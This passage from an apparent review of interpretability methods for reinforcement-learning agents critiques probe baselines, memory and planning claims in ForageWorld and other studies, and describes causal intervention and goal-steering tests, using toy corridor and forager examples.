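If the agent sees its position and energy, the two readings are enough to determine its direction everywhere except at cell 4, where the energy is 7 both ways. The agent passes cell 4 twice per cycle, and a guess is right half the time, so the best possible baseline is right on 11 steps out of 12. If the agent sees only its position, the direction can be determined only at the two ends. Guesses on the other ten steps are right half the time, so the best baseline is right on 2 + 5 = 7 steps out of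 12.

| What the baseline uses | Correct per 12 steps | What a perfect probe adds |
|---|---|---|
| Position and energy, combined in any way | 11 | 8 percentage points |
| Position and energy, in a weighted sum | 9 | 25 points |
| Position only | 7 | 42 points |

The same perfect probe result is therefore weak evidence of memory in one version of the world and strong evidence in another. In the middle row, a linear baseline makes the memory look three times as important as it is.

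Even an 8-point gain over the baseline can reflect a real memory, because the whole gain comes from cell 4. On the steps at cell 4 alone, the probe is right every time and the baseline is right half the time. For the memoryless agent that pauses at cell 6, the flexible baseline is already perfect, so the probe correctly shows no gain.

A researcher can measure how far back a memory reaches by giving the baseline more history. In the corridor, the previous position alone is enough to determine the direction, so a probe could be perfect even if the agent remembered only one step. If the recurrent state still predicts something that the last 20 observations do not, the agent's memory of it goes back more than 20 steps.

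### A network that has learned nothing

Another control uses an untrained network. A recurrent network mixes its inputs over time even when its weights are random, so its state carries traces of the past. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in virtual copies of real houses. Its agents had no vision and sensed only their own movement. They were given the goal's position relative to the start, yet they reached the goal in about 95% of attempts in unfamiliar houses.

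A decoder could draw a floor plan of the area around a blind agent's path from the agent's memory at the end of a trip. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues led an untrained network along the same paths and trained another decoder on its memory. The decoded plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones, so the trained agents had learned to store information about their surroundings.

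The result was different for agents with a depth camera. On the same measure, the trained agent scored 40.1% and the untrained network 42.9%, although the trained agent did better on a second measure. Without the untrained network as a control, these agents would have appeared to have better maps than the blind ones.

### How the ForageWorld agents learned to forage

Simmons-Edler and colleagues presented the ForageWorld study at NeurIPS 2025. Their main agent had 512 recurrent units and about 6.5 million weights. They trained it with PPO for 3 billion steps, from five random seeds, and froze the weights before testing it in new arenas.

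The agent also had an extra task, called the position objective here. At every step, it had to report its position relative to its starting point, and training penalised the squared error of its answer. The agent can't observe its position, so it has to use path integration, which means keeping track of its own moves, as many animals do.

Early in training, the agents stayed near the starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 of roughly 46,000 rounds of training, their behaviour changed abruptly. They travelled much farther, balanced food against water better and made more tools, and they gradually became better at dealing with predators. The reward curve showed only part of this change. The baseline settings also start removing weights from the network at step 20,000, so the timing alone doesn't show that the agents had reached a new stage of learning.

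A trained agent begins each life by exploring in widening loops that start and end near the centre of the arena. It then mostly travels directly between food patches it has already found. It eats about once every 90 steps and sleeps for about a quarter of all steps.

To find out how the agents chose between patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked at each agent's situation 50 steps before each meal at a known patch. They fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 such decisions by five agents, using measures of each patch's history to predict whether the agent would choose it. A positive coefficient means the agents favoured patches that scored higher on that measure.

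| History of the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.60 |
| Cows seen there | 0.53 |
| Error in the agent's reported position there | 0.09 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.09 |
| Earlier meals there | −0.08 |
| Time spent there | −0.06 |
| Drinks taken there | 0.01 (not significant) |

The agents mainly returned to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. The other effects are small. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent longer, but the fitted coefficient is negative. The model explains a modest share of the choices (pseudo-R² = 0.12).

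The effect of recency may partly be an effect of distance, because an agent is usually still close to a patch it left recently and the model has no variable for the distance to each patch. Berg's version included distance and was fitted to agents with a different type of recurrent network. Those agents preferred nearby patches and, separately, recent ones. In that version predators had no significant effect, and time spent at a patch made a return more likely. The preference for recent patches and the tendency to avoid patches where the agent had eaten a lot appear in both versions, so they are the safest findings.

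This regression uses behaviour alone, but it is good evidence of memory because the agent often sets off for patches that are out of view. *ForageWorld* (Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same project, reports that some had been out of view for hundreds of steps.

### What the probes found

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained ridge probes to predict the agent's past and future positions from its current recurrent state. When they measured position from the agent's starting point, the probes did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, and accuracy improved during training. The probes did no better than chance when they measured position from the agent itself, which they call egocentric.

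They also trained altered versions of the agent.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No recurrent memory | Got trapped in local loops and died much sooner |
| 64 recurrent units instead of 512 | Learned much less well |
| 128 units, with most weights removed | Also learned less well |
| 512 units, with 90% of weights removed | Earned about the same reward; probes predicted position somewhat better |
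| No position objective | Earned less in large arenas but not in small ones; probes fell to chance |
| Can see only ahead | Learned faster at first and searched more densely |
| Can't harm predators | Moved and survived much as before, so the agents mostly relied on evasion |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude from the probes and the agents' behaviour that the agents plan, despite having no explicit world model. In an April 2026 article, they call the predictability of future positions a strong indicator of planning. They stress that nothing in the training rewarded the agent for planning or predicting the future.

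### What remains without the position objective

The fifth row of the table seriously weakens this conclusion. Without the position objective, the probes could no longer predict past or future positions at all. Berg found the same in the other type of network. The need to survive therefore did not make the agent's position readable from its recurrent state. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that this required the position objective.

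The objective also makes it harder to say that the agent lacks a world model. The agent has no world model in the paper's sense, which is a separate module for predicting the world. But an agent that updates its estimate of its position from its own moves has a small part of a world model in the broader sense, and the objective trained that part directly.

The authors could reply that the objective concerned only the present. Nobody trained the agent to report where it would be in 50 steps, so the information about its future must have come from elsewhere. This is their best argument, but it holds only if the probes found something about the future that doesn't follow from the agent's current position.

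### Is the chance baseline strong enough?

The study's chance level is the agent's average displacement, which Berg explains as the error of a probe with no information about the agent's position. For positions measured from the starting point, this is roughly the error from always guessing the centre of the agent's range.

This is too easy to beat. An agent moves at most one cell per step and often stays put, so a probe can predict the agent's future position fairly well from its current position alone.

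Suppose the agent's positions along each axis have a standard deviation of 10 cells around the starting point, and the correlation ρ between its position now and its position 50 steps later is 0.8. Always guessing the centre gives an error of 10 cells. The best linear prediction from the current position alone gives an error of

10·√(1 − ρ²) = 6 cells.

The probe beats chance by 40% without knowing anything about where the agent is heading.

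Now measure the future position from the agent itself, so that the target is how far it will move and in which direction. The typical size of that movement is

10·√(2(1 − ρ)) = 6.3 cells,

which becomes the new chance level. The probe's error is still 6 cells, because subtracting a known position from the target doesn't make it any easier or harder to predict. The advantage over chance has shrunk to 5%, which would be easy to miss in a noisy experiment.

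These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the ForageWorld results, where the probes clearly succeed when position is measured from the starting point and fail when it is measured from the agent. It also explains why the probes can decode positions about equally far into the past and the future, since an agent's current position is as good a guide to where it recently was as to where it will soon be.

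The failure of the egocentric probes is therefore important evidence that the recurrent state does not hold a planned route in a form that a linear probe could read. If it did, the probes should have predicted the agent's next movements better than chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead take the failure as a sign that the agents use a map-like frame of reference, comparable to an insect's compass.

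They define "egocentric" in two ways, as relative to the agent and as relative to the direction its body is facing. This complicates the result because coordinates that turn with the body would be harder for a linear probe to predict. Berg used displacement without turning the coordinates and got nearly the same result. The probe's error was close to chance at most offsets, but slightly lower over the previous 20 steps. This suggests the agent has a short memory of its recent movement, but there was no similar evidence of a plan.

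A better baseline would give the same type of probe the agent's true position, its last several moves and its current observation, including whether it is asleep. A sleeping agent can't move, so its near future is easy to predict. Only the predictive accuracy that the recurrent state adds to this baseline could be evidence of a plan.

### Predictable agents that do not plan

Even a probe that beat the better baseline might be detecting a habit. The pausing agent in the corridor repeats the same lap every 13 steps. At cell 3 with an energy of 8, it is two steps into its lap. One hundred steps later, after seven more laps and nine steps, it will be back at cell 3, heading left. A flexible probe could predict its position at any future time without error, even though the agent neither remembers nor plans anything. A forager that makes regular rounds of a few food patches would be predictable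 for similar reasons.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a related effect in trained Sokoban agents. They trained networks to predict an agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One of the agents was MuZero, which searches through possible futures before it moves. Networks given only MuZero's current state and action were right 40% of the time. Adding the agent's internal plan raised this to 87%.

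The hidden activity of an ordinary agent with no planning procedure also helped, but much less. Chung and colleagues point out that the network may represent the current board in a form that is easier to learn from. Hidden activity can therefore moderately outperform an observation baseline even if the agent has no plan, particularly when the baseline has limited training data.

The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues show a clearer separation between memory and foresight. The decoders predicted displacement from the agent's current position, so knowing only where the agent was did not help them. To estimate chance performance, the researchers trained the same decoders on memories from unrelated trips. For positions 100 steps in the past, the decoders' error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for chance. The decoders could predict 10 steps into the future, but further ahead they did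 no better than chance, and on one measure did worse.

The agents had long memories and navigated well, but their distant future could not be read from their internal state. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this to backtracking. An agent that predicted a dead end would avoid it, so an agent that enters one can't have predicted that it would have to turn back.

### How much of the planning claim survives

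The ForageWorld results are much stronger evidence that the agents use memory than that they plan. Agents without recurrence did badly, and the full agents returned to patches that were out of view depending on what had happened there. The position objective also improved their results in large arenas, which suggests that knowing their position helped them.

However, Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that removing the objective had little visible effect on how the agents moved, though Badman and colleagues report that agents trained with it explored more of the arena. If agents still return to patches when no linear probe can find their position, the behaviour doesn't depend on the kind of map the probes detected. The agents may store their position in a nonlinear form, or find their way by some other means.

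The same limitation means the probe results can't refute the planning claim outright. A linear probe could miss a plan stored as "go to the second patch", because the resulting movement depends on both where that patch is and where the agent is now. The authors also suggest that planning may be a matter of degree. But the data don't support the April 2026 article's description of agents planning visits hundreds of steps ahead. The regression reaches 50 steps ahead of a meal, and the probes at most 100.

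A fairer test would look at moments when an agent is leaving a lake and knows of food patches in two directions. If a probe could identify which patch the agent will visit before it turns towards either one, and a baseline given the agent's position, recent moves and current observation could not, the agent would probably have already chosen a destination. Bush and colleagues treat successful probes as only the first step towards showing that an agent plans. They require evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them.

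### Which units carry position

Pruning away 90% of the weights made position easier to read without reducing the reward. Berg found that the information was also concentrated in a few units. A probe using the 50 most influential of the 512 units did almost as well as one using all of them, while a probe using the 50 least influential did no better than chance.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that pruned networks separate the units that predict the past from those that predict the future more clearly than full networks do, especially at longer offsets, but Berg reports more overlap in the pruned network. Separate units would fit the idea of a distinct plan for the future, while heavy overlap would be expected if both probes mostly read the current position.

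The difference may come from the type of recurrent network, but ridge weights are also an unreliable guide to what a unit does. When two units carry the same information, the penalty spreads the weight between them, and a small change in the data can shift it. Berg's comparison of 50 units avoids some of this problem because it measures how well the probe works without the other units. But Berg removed the other units only from the probe's input. The agent still had all 512, so the comparison can't show whether it uses the 50 most influential units to navigate.

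## Changing the agent's internals and watching what it does

Probes could decode a ForageWorld agent's position from its recurrent state, but that did not show whether the agent uses this information to navigate. A researcher can test this by changing the stored position while the agent is running and checking whether it walks somewhere else.

### Why an agent may store a fact without using it

A recurrent network mixes everything it receives into its state, and training puts little pressure on it to remove harmless information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later computation doesn't use. A fact may also be readable only because it can be worked out from other things the agent uses. For example, the place where the pausing corridor agent last ate can be worked out from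 its position and energy.

Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activity representing the objects between images changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from that activity. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately, but the swap no longer changed the answer.

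### Four ways to intervene

Let h be the recurrent state and u a unit vector along which h seems to store a fact. Then u·h is the component of h along u.

| Intervention | Change to the state | What a clear effect shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a signal | h − (u·h − c)·u, where c is a neutral value | Behaviour depends on this direction | The agent may never have held the value c, or a second copy may take over |
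| Reset the memory | Replace h with the state at the start of an episode | The agent needs something from its past | The starting state also has a meaning |
| Swap activity | Replace h, or only its part along u, with values from another run | The content of the other run carries over | A partial swap can combine values that never occur together |
| Add a direction | h + α·v | Moving the state along v pushes behaviour a particular way | A large α can overwhelm the rest of the network |

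*Amnesic Probing* (2020) argued that if a language model uses a property, erasing that property should change what the model does. The result of erasing it depends on the replacement value c. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists four options for this value (zero, the average, a value taken from another input and an optimised value) and says researchers often don't state which one they used.

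Suppose a corridor agent stores +1 for "go right" and −1 for "go left", and holds each value half the time. Erasing the memory by setting it to zero or to its average gives the same value, 0, which the agent has never held. If its rule is "go right when the memory plus 0.1 is positive", erasing the memory sends it right. If the rule subtracts 0.1 instead, erasing the memory sends it left. Both rules work perfectly when the memory is intact, so the direction the agent takes after erasure depends on which rule training happened to produce.

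Resetting the agent's memory to its starting state can be similarly misleading. Every life in the corridor begins at cell 1, so the starting state already means "go right". Resetting the memory while the agent is heading right changes nothing, and a researcher who tried it only then would wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use its memory.

Redundancy can also hide a memory that the agent uses. Suppose the agent keeps two copies of its direction, m₁ and m₂, and goes right when m₁ + 0.8·m₂ is positive. Both are +1 while it travels right. Erasing m₁ leaves 0.8 and erasing m₂ leaves 1, so the agent keeps going right and each copy looks unnecessary. But setting m₁ to −1, its normal value when the agent travels left, gives −0.2, and the agent turns around. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally that changing one component can be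 enough to flip a decision even when removing any single component is not.

To add a direction, researchers often take v to be the average state in one situation minus the average in another, such as "food to the left" minus "food to the right". Bush and colleagues instead used the weight vectors of their own probes. Adding these to the state of a Sokoban agent made it form and carry out worse plans, which is much stronger evidence that the agent uses these directions than the accuracy of the probes is.

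### Flipping one memory in the corridor

The corridor shows how specific a good prediction can be. In one example, an agent walks back and forth without pausing, following a stored direction. It eats at cell 1, sets off with 10 units of energy, and reaches cell 4 at step 3 with 7 units left. The researcher then changes only the stored direction, from right to left.

| Step | Untouched agent | After the flip |
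|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cell 4, energy 7 | Cell 4, energy 7 |
| 4 | Cell 5, energy 6 | Cell 3, energy 6 |
| 5 | Cell 6, energy 5 | Cell 2, energy 5 |
| 6 | Cell 7, energy 4, eats | Cell 1, energy 4, finds no food |
| 10 | Cell 3, energy 6, on its way back | Dead |

Once the agent is back at cell 1, no action can save it, because the food there returns only at step 12 and cell 7 is six steps away. But its death at step 10 proves little by itself, because any agent that misses its next meal dies then. If the intervention had simply stopped it from moving, the agent would have died at cell 4, also at step 10. The evidence is that the agent instead turns immediately, walks straight to cell 1 and arrives with 4 units of energy.

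Two more predictions make the test harder to pass by luck. If the researcher flips the direction at cell 4 on the way back from cell 7, the agent should return to cell 7, find nothing and die at step 16. If the researcher flips it at step 3 and restores it one step later, the agent should turn round again, reach cell 7 at step 8 with 2 units left, and survive.

Suppose the pausing agent's network also stores which way the agent is going. The same flip should not affect this agent, because it steers by its energy gauge. To turn it back at cell 4, the researcher has to make the gauge read one unit too low from then on. The readings at cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 are then 6, 5, 4 and 3, as on its usual leftward trip. The first agent would ignore the false gauge. The two interventions therefore show which agent uses its stored direction, even if probes read the direction perfectly from both networks.

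The false reading has to last more than one step. Otherwise, the pausing agent arrives at cell 3 with a true reading of 6. It normally sees 8 or 5 there, so nothing in its training determines what it does next.

### States the network never enters

That stray reading is a simple case of the most general problem with interventions, which is that an agent's behaviour in an artificial state may reveal little about how it works in natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce an artificial state. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius r, and a researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another. Both original states are inside the circle, but the combined state can lie as far as √2·r from its centre. They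 also found that three common intervention methods moved the activity of real language models away from its usual range.

Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore the direction of the change, but it can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. They then added the average difference between the classes to inputs from class B. Both kinds of class B input flipped to A, but for one of them, the whole score of 0.5 came from the third unit. Similarly, a foraging agent might turn left when the experimenter adds "food to the left", but only because the unnatural state has triggered its response to predators.

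Checking how far the altered state lies from natural ones may not catch this. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew exactly which successful interventions depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural state was worse than guessing at identifying these false successes. A better test restricted later units to their natural range and measured how much of the decision disappeared, but it often failed when the planted pathway kept each unit within that range.

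The results depended heavily on how the intervention was chosen. When Liu and Chen trained an intervention to produce the desired answer on the same task, 81 to 100% of its successes came mainly through planted pathways that their test could detect. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. The danger is therefore greatest when a researcher searches many possible changes for one that works.

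In a small world, the experimenter can guard against creating unnatural states by finding two natural moments that differ only in the agent's memory. The corridor agent that does not pause has one such pair. It observes the same position and energy at cell 4 at steps 3 and 9, while travelling in opposite directions, so a researcher can replace its whole recurrent state at step 3 with the one from step 9. Both the new state and its combination with the observation occur in the agent's ordinary life. This swap shows that the memory as a whole determines the route. Finding which part of the memory stores the direction still requires a partial swap, which may create a state that never occurs naturally.

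### Redirecting trained agents

Swaps have worked in trained gridworld agents. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied a transformer that sees up to 32 of its most recent steps directly and compresses everything earlier into a small summary. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark 8×8 room for a key and then a door. Their positions stay fixed between attempts, so remembering them helps. The agent completed about 29 doors in 500 steps, compared with 2 for an agent trained without the summary.

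A linear probe could read the key's position from the summary well, and the door's position less well. Wang and colleagues then replaced one room's summary with another room's. On the next attempt, the agent was far more likely to first visit the cell where the key had been in the other room. It also completed fewer doors over the rest of the task than an agent whose summary they had cleared once. Damage alone would not send an agent to a particular wrong cell, so the summary's content must have guided it.

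The effect of repeatedly clearing the summary was harder to interpret. On a card-counting task and a long maze task, the agent whose summary was cleared performed much worse than an agent trained without one from the start. Lost information can't explain the whole difference, because both agents had access to the same recent steps. The agent whose summary was cleared had also never learned to act without it. A fall in performance after a reset therefore reflects both the value of the memory and the agent's lack of practice without it.

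An intervention that improves performance avoids much of this difficulty. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained recurrent agents with a view of only 3×3 cells on random 10×10 mazes. After reaching the goal, an agent returned to the start with its memory intact, and its route became shorter over repeated attempts. The agent typically took about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but only about 50 when Li and Liu injected the recurrent state associated with the best route.

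They also found the directions in the state that correlated most with the shape of the agent's path. Randomising everything else kept the time near 50 steps, while randomising those directions returned it to 250. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes the same kind of experiment and concludes that the uncorrelated directions are causally irrelevant to the task. That conclusion is too strong, because those directions might matter while the agent is still exploring, before it has a solution to store. The result also doesn't show that the agent has the world model mentioned in Li and Liu's title, since an injected list of turns would speed up the agent just as an injected map would. One could distinguish a list from a map by blocking the stored route and seeing whether the agent takes a sensible detour.

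The closest trained example to the corridor flip comes from foragers in a continuous world. In *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) used simulated evolution to produce a recurrent controller with 40 hidden units. With no food around, the foragers gathered, and did so more tightly when their reserves were low. Two of the hidden units changed steadily with the reserve.

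Chaturvedi and colleagues placed a motionless neighbour 50 units ahead of a forager and held the two hidden units at the values they normally take when the reserve is 10. The forager's actual reserve stayed above 10, and the forager still received the correct reading.

| Actual reserve | Steps to reach the neighbour, units free | Steps with the two units held at their low-reserve value |
|---|---|---|
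| 20 | 1,411 | 86 |
| 25 | 3,192 | 507 |
| 30 | 8,476 | 627 |
| 35 | Not within 10,000 | 709 |

The forager approached much sooner at every level, as the interpretation predicts, so these units affect behaviour. The size of the effect varied between training runs. Freezing any two of the 40 units might change how a forager moves, so it would be useful to compare this result with freezing two units that do not track the reserve. It would also be useful to set the original two units to their full-reserve values in a hungry forager, which should delay its approach.

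### What Hayes's probes found

Hayes combined probes and interventions in the 7×7 energy task. The study compared nine policies: a random one, a hand-written rule, a recurrent network and six spiking variants. In a spiking network, each unit builds up an internal value, its membrane state, and sends a signal when that value crosses a threshold. Hayes trained each learned policy from 20 random seeds and tested every policy for 1,000 episodes per seed in each of ten versions of the task, for a total of 1.8 million episodes.

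An episode counted as a success if the agent ate all three resources, touched threats fewer than three times, and succeeded in at least half of its attempts to eat. The recurrent agent did best overall on the harder versions. Hayes then asked whether an agent's internal activity early in an episode predicted later success.

The study reports ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three failures score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Rare conditions do not inflate the measure. Energy was low in only about 10% of Hayes's event samples, but a probe that always predicted "not low" would still score 0.5.

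Early internal activity predicted success with a ROC-AUC of 0.715 in the recurrent agent and up to 0.802 in the spiking ones, compared with about 0.5 when Hayes shuffled the labels. The next table gives averages for probes using different groups of features.

| Features given to the probe | Later success | Low energy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built memory trace | 0.841 | 0.798 |
| Output layer of the policy | 0.791 | 0.682 |
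| All internal features | 0.768 | 0.957 |
| Internal dynamics | 0.760 | 0.952 |
| Internal dynamics without explicit energy terms | 0.755 | 0.927 |
| Observation | 0.757 | 1.000 |
| Observation without energy | 0.691 | 0.663 |
| Core recurrent or spiking state | 0.660 | 0.916 |
| Core state without explicit energy terms | 0.628 | 0.886 |

Internal dynamics predicted success better than the current observation did, but only by 0.003, or three more correct rankings in every thousand pairs. The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the internal activity contains some information about success, but not that it contains more than the observation does. The hand-built trace was the best predictor, which shows that recent history matters in this task but isn't evidence that training produced a memory.

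The comparison may still understate how well the learned state predicts success. Hayes tested each probe on agents from training seeds that were not used to fit it. The trace and the observation mean the same thing in every agent, but hidden units do not, so a probe of hidden activity transfers less well. All internal features together also predicted success worse than the trace alone, which suggests that the extra features interfered with the probe. A direct test would fit separate probes for each network and check whether adding its internal state to the observation and trace improves the prediction.

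Some of the predictive power could also have a simpler explanation. Success rates ranged from almost perfect to zero across the ten versions of the task. If the probe data pooled these versions, a probe could do well by recognising the version, since missing or unreliable cues affect the observation, the trace and the network. It would then be predicting the difficulty of the task rather than how a particular life would go. Specific events were much harder to predict, with ROC-AUC between 0.58 and 0.65 for food contact, a successful meal or a threat within five steps.

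The energy result has a similar weakness. Low energy remained readable at 0.927 after Hayes removed the explicit energy terms from the probe's features, and Hayes reasonably takes this as a sign that information about energy is spread through the network. But the agent still received its energy level at every step, so its network would probably carry traces of that number in many places, whether or not it needed them.

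### What happened when Hayes interfered

Hayes made eleven kinds of change to five trained agents without retraining them, and measured the effects. The final column gives the number of agents whose success rate and early prediction of success both fell.

| Change | Success rate (percentage points) | Episodes with nothing eaten (percentage points) | Agents with both falls, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
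| Remove membrane persistence | −44.7 | +43.0 | 1 |
| Raise the operating temperature to 1.00 | −40.8 | +45.7 | 3 |
| Zero the contact sensor | −37.3 | +36.8 | 1 |
| Zero the trace | −31.3 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Remove recurrent current | −24.6 | +22.2 | 1 |
| Zero the trace and reset the state | −24.0 | +24.1 | 2 |
| Reset the state at every step | −21.4 | +16.8 | 0 |
| Remove energy-based modulation | −3.8 | +3.9 | 2 |
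| Zero the contact part of the trace | −2.8 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Remove oscillatory gating | −2.2 | +2.4 | 1 |
| Replace the energy reading with a neutral value | −0.8 | −2.5 | 1 |

In the last row, taking away the agents' energy reading hardly affected their success, even though information about low energy was almost perfectly readable. The simplest explanation is that success in this task depends little on knowing one's energy, and that much of the readable information was unused. But the agents may also have estimated their energy from the time elapsed and their recent meals, or opposite effects in different agents may have cancelled out. The test gives little support to the claim that the agents use information about their energy to survive, though it doesn't undermine the claim that they encode it.

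The trained agents depend on the trace. Without it, they still almost always ate something, but they finished the task safely and efficiently much less often, and success fell by 31.3 points. Resetting the recurrent state as well reduced that fall to 24.0 points, although far more agents then ate nothing. If the changes only removed information, removing more should not help. Zeroing the trace alone may have lowered success more because the agents never met a zeroed trace with an intact recurrent state in training. Hayes acknowledges that the changes can create such unfamiliar states, and that they show what a trained agent depends on, not what it would need to learn the task.

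The largest drops in performance are the weakest evidence of what the agents remember. Without membrane persistence, a spiking unit can't accumulate input, so the network stops working properly whatever information it was carrying.

Hayes also counted how often success and internal prediction fell together, because damage to an internal pattern that supports good behaviour should weaken both. This happened in 13 of the 55 combinations of agent and change. But Hayes points out that prediction can improve when behaviour gets worse, because an agent that always fails in the same way is easy to predict. Zeroing the trace and resetting the state both greatly reduced success, but neither produced any joint falls.

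The count of 13 also needs to be compared with chance. If success fell in half of the combinations and prediction rose or fell at random, both would fall together in about 14. Some combinations could hardly have counted, because the recurrent agent has no membrane persistence to remove. The 13 cases are therefore weak evidence that the patterns found by the probes drive behaviour.

### Why zeroing an input says less

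Zeroing the contact sensor cut success by 37 points. The agents use the sensor to tell when they are standing on food, so almost any design would do worse without it, whether it relied on a reflex, a remembered route or a planner. The experiment shows that the agents need this information, but not how they use it.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also removed the input that let their foragers sense one another. The average distance to the nearest neighbour then stayed at about 36 units instead of settling at about 17. This confirmed only that gathering depends on sensing other foragers. Holding two hidden units at their low-reserve value, with every sensor working, tested a more specific idea about how reserves influence the foragers' approach to one another.

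A researcher can run a precise test by replacing an input with another realistic value, as with the false gauge in the corridor, but this shows only which information the agent depends on. Changing an internal variable also shows where the agent stores that information and in what form.

Hayes's agents would suit such a test. A researcher could find pairs of moments with the same position, cues and elapsed time but different energy levels, then copy the differing part of the internal state from one moment into the other. The energy reading would have to match the copied state, or stay neutral, so that the next observation did not undo the change. If the agents use their stored energy level, a well-fed agent given the state from a hungry moment should start to act hungry, for example by taking food close to a threat when it would otherwise have stayed away.

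## Testing whether the agent has goals and plans

An agent that uses its stored energy level may still contain nothing that corresponds to a goal, because the level could just make the agent more likely to step towards any food it sees. Before concluding that an agent has goals or plans, a researcher has to rule out simpler designs that would produce the same movements.

### Three designs that can look alike

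A reflex turns what the agent currently senses into an action, as in "if thirsty and water is to the left, go left". A network with thousands of reflexes can look purposeful in every situation that resembles its training.

A stored goal is an internal variable that represents a goal, such as "water". It persists when the view changes, and the same view can lead to different actions under different goals. The agent in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) is a clear example because it is a C program, not a trained network. It has persistent memory and internal goals, which are subroutines that organise its behaviour.

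A search compares possible sequences of actions by their predicted results, and the agent acts on the best one. These designs can be combined. A search can use a stored goal to judge outcomes, and a stored goal can also just switch between sets of reflexes.

Suppose a forager stands at a fork with 12 units of water, and each step uses one unit. The left path reaches a lake in 6 steps and the right path reaches it in 10. The agent saw earlier that a rock now blocks the fifth cell of the left path. If it follows its usual reflex and goes left, it walks 4 steps, meets the rock, walks 4 steps back, and dies 4 steps along the right path. An agent with the stored goal "water" and a habit of taking the shorter path dies in the same place. An agent that searches over possible routes goes right at once and arrives with 2 units to spare.

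The agent might also go right without searching. If rocks often fell on paths during training, it may have learned a reflex for avoiding them. The researcher needs to test the agent on an arrangement it has never encountered, and preferably find some sign inside the agent that it considered the left path and rejected it.

| Test | Reflexes only | Stored goal plus reflexes | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
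| Hide the lake once the agent has set off, and put berries in view | Turns to the berries | Keeps going to the lake | Takes the berries only if the detour is worth it |
| Copy in the internal state from a moment with the same view, when the agent was heading for food | No change | Heads for food | Heads for food by a route that suits the current map |
| Block a familiar route at a place the agent remembers but can't see | Walks up to the block | Walks up to the block | Takes another route from the start |
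| Give the agent extra time to compute before it moves | No change | No change | Chooses better at difficult forks |

Retargeting means finding the part of a system that sets the goal of its search and writing in a different goal. Wentworth (2022) proposed this for advanced systems under the name "retargeting the search." It is a demanding version of the state-copying test because the agent has to pursue the new goal competently, including any steps that must come first.

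### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a preliminary attempt to do this in Craftax, the survival game on which ForageWorld is based. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that received a buffer of past observations and was trained with PPO for 1 billion steps. Craftax seemed a promising place to find goals because many of its tasks have prerequisites. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The tasks also share skills such as navigation and combat, so an agent could benefit from a general ability that it can direct toward different goals.

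The author first trained linear probes to predict four things from the agent's activity:

- the next achievement it would complete
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square in view that it would interact with.

The probes were accurate, but the observation baselines were about as accurate. An agent's view and inventory often make its next step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activity did not make it pursue other goals. The author concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

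The probe result supports this conclusion less than it seems to. An agent could set an internal variable to "water" whenever its drink level falls below 5, and steer by that variable. This agent would have a stored goal, but because its drink level is part of its observation, a suitable baseline could predict the goal perfectly, and a probe of its internal activity could do no better.

The failed steering is better evidence, but it also has another possible explanation. A probe uses any information that helps it predict. If the agent usually mines coal when coal is in view, a probe for "will gather coal next" may learn the direction that represents seeing coal. Adding that direction might not give the agent a new goal.

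*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) examines the limits of such methods in a gridworld agent with two routes to the same goal. The usual method compares the agent's activity on the two routes, but it labels every step of a run with the route taken, even steps where the choice of route made no difference. The paper instead uses one gradient update to fit the added direction to the desired behaviour itself. A similar method might steer the Craftax agent where the probe directions failed. Researchers would have to check any success carefully, because Liu and Chen found that interventions trained to produce a chosen answer can easily work through the wrong mechanism.

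### Transplanting weights

The author's other approach was to look for goals in the weights.

1. Continue training the agent for 50 million steps with a reward for only one task, and heavily penalise changes to the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed, and copy the most-changed ones into the original agent.
3. Run the original agent for 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward it earns.

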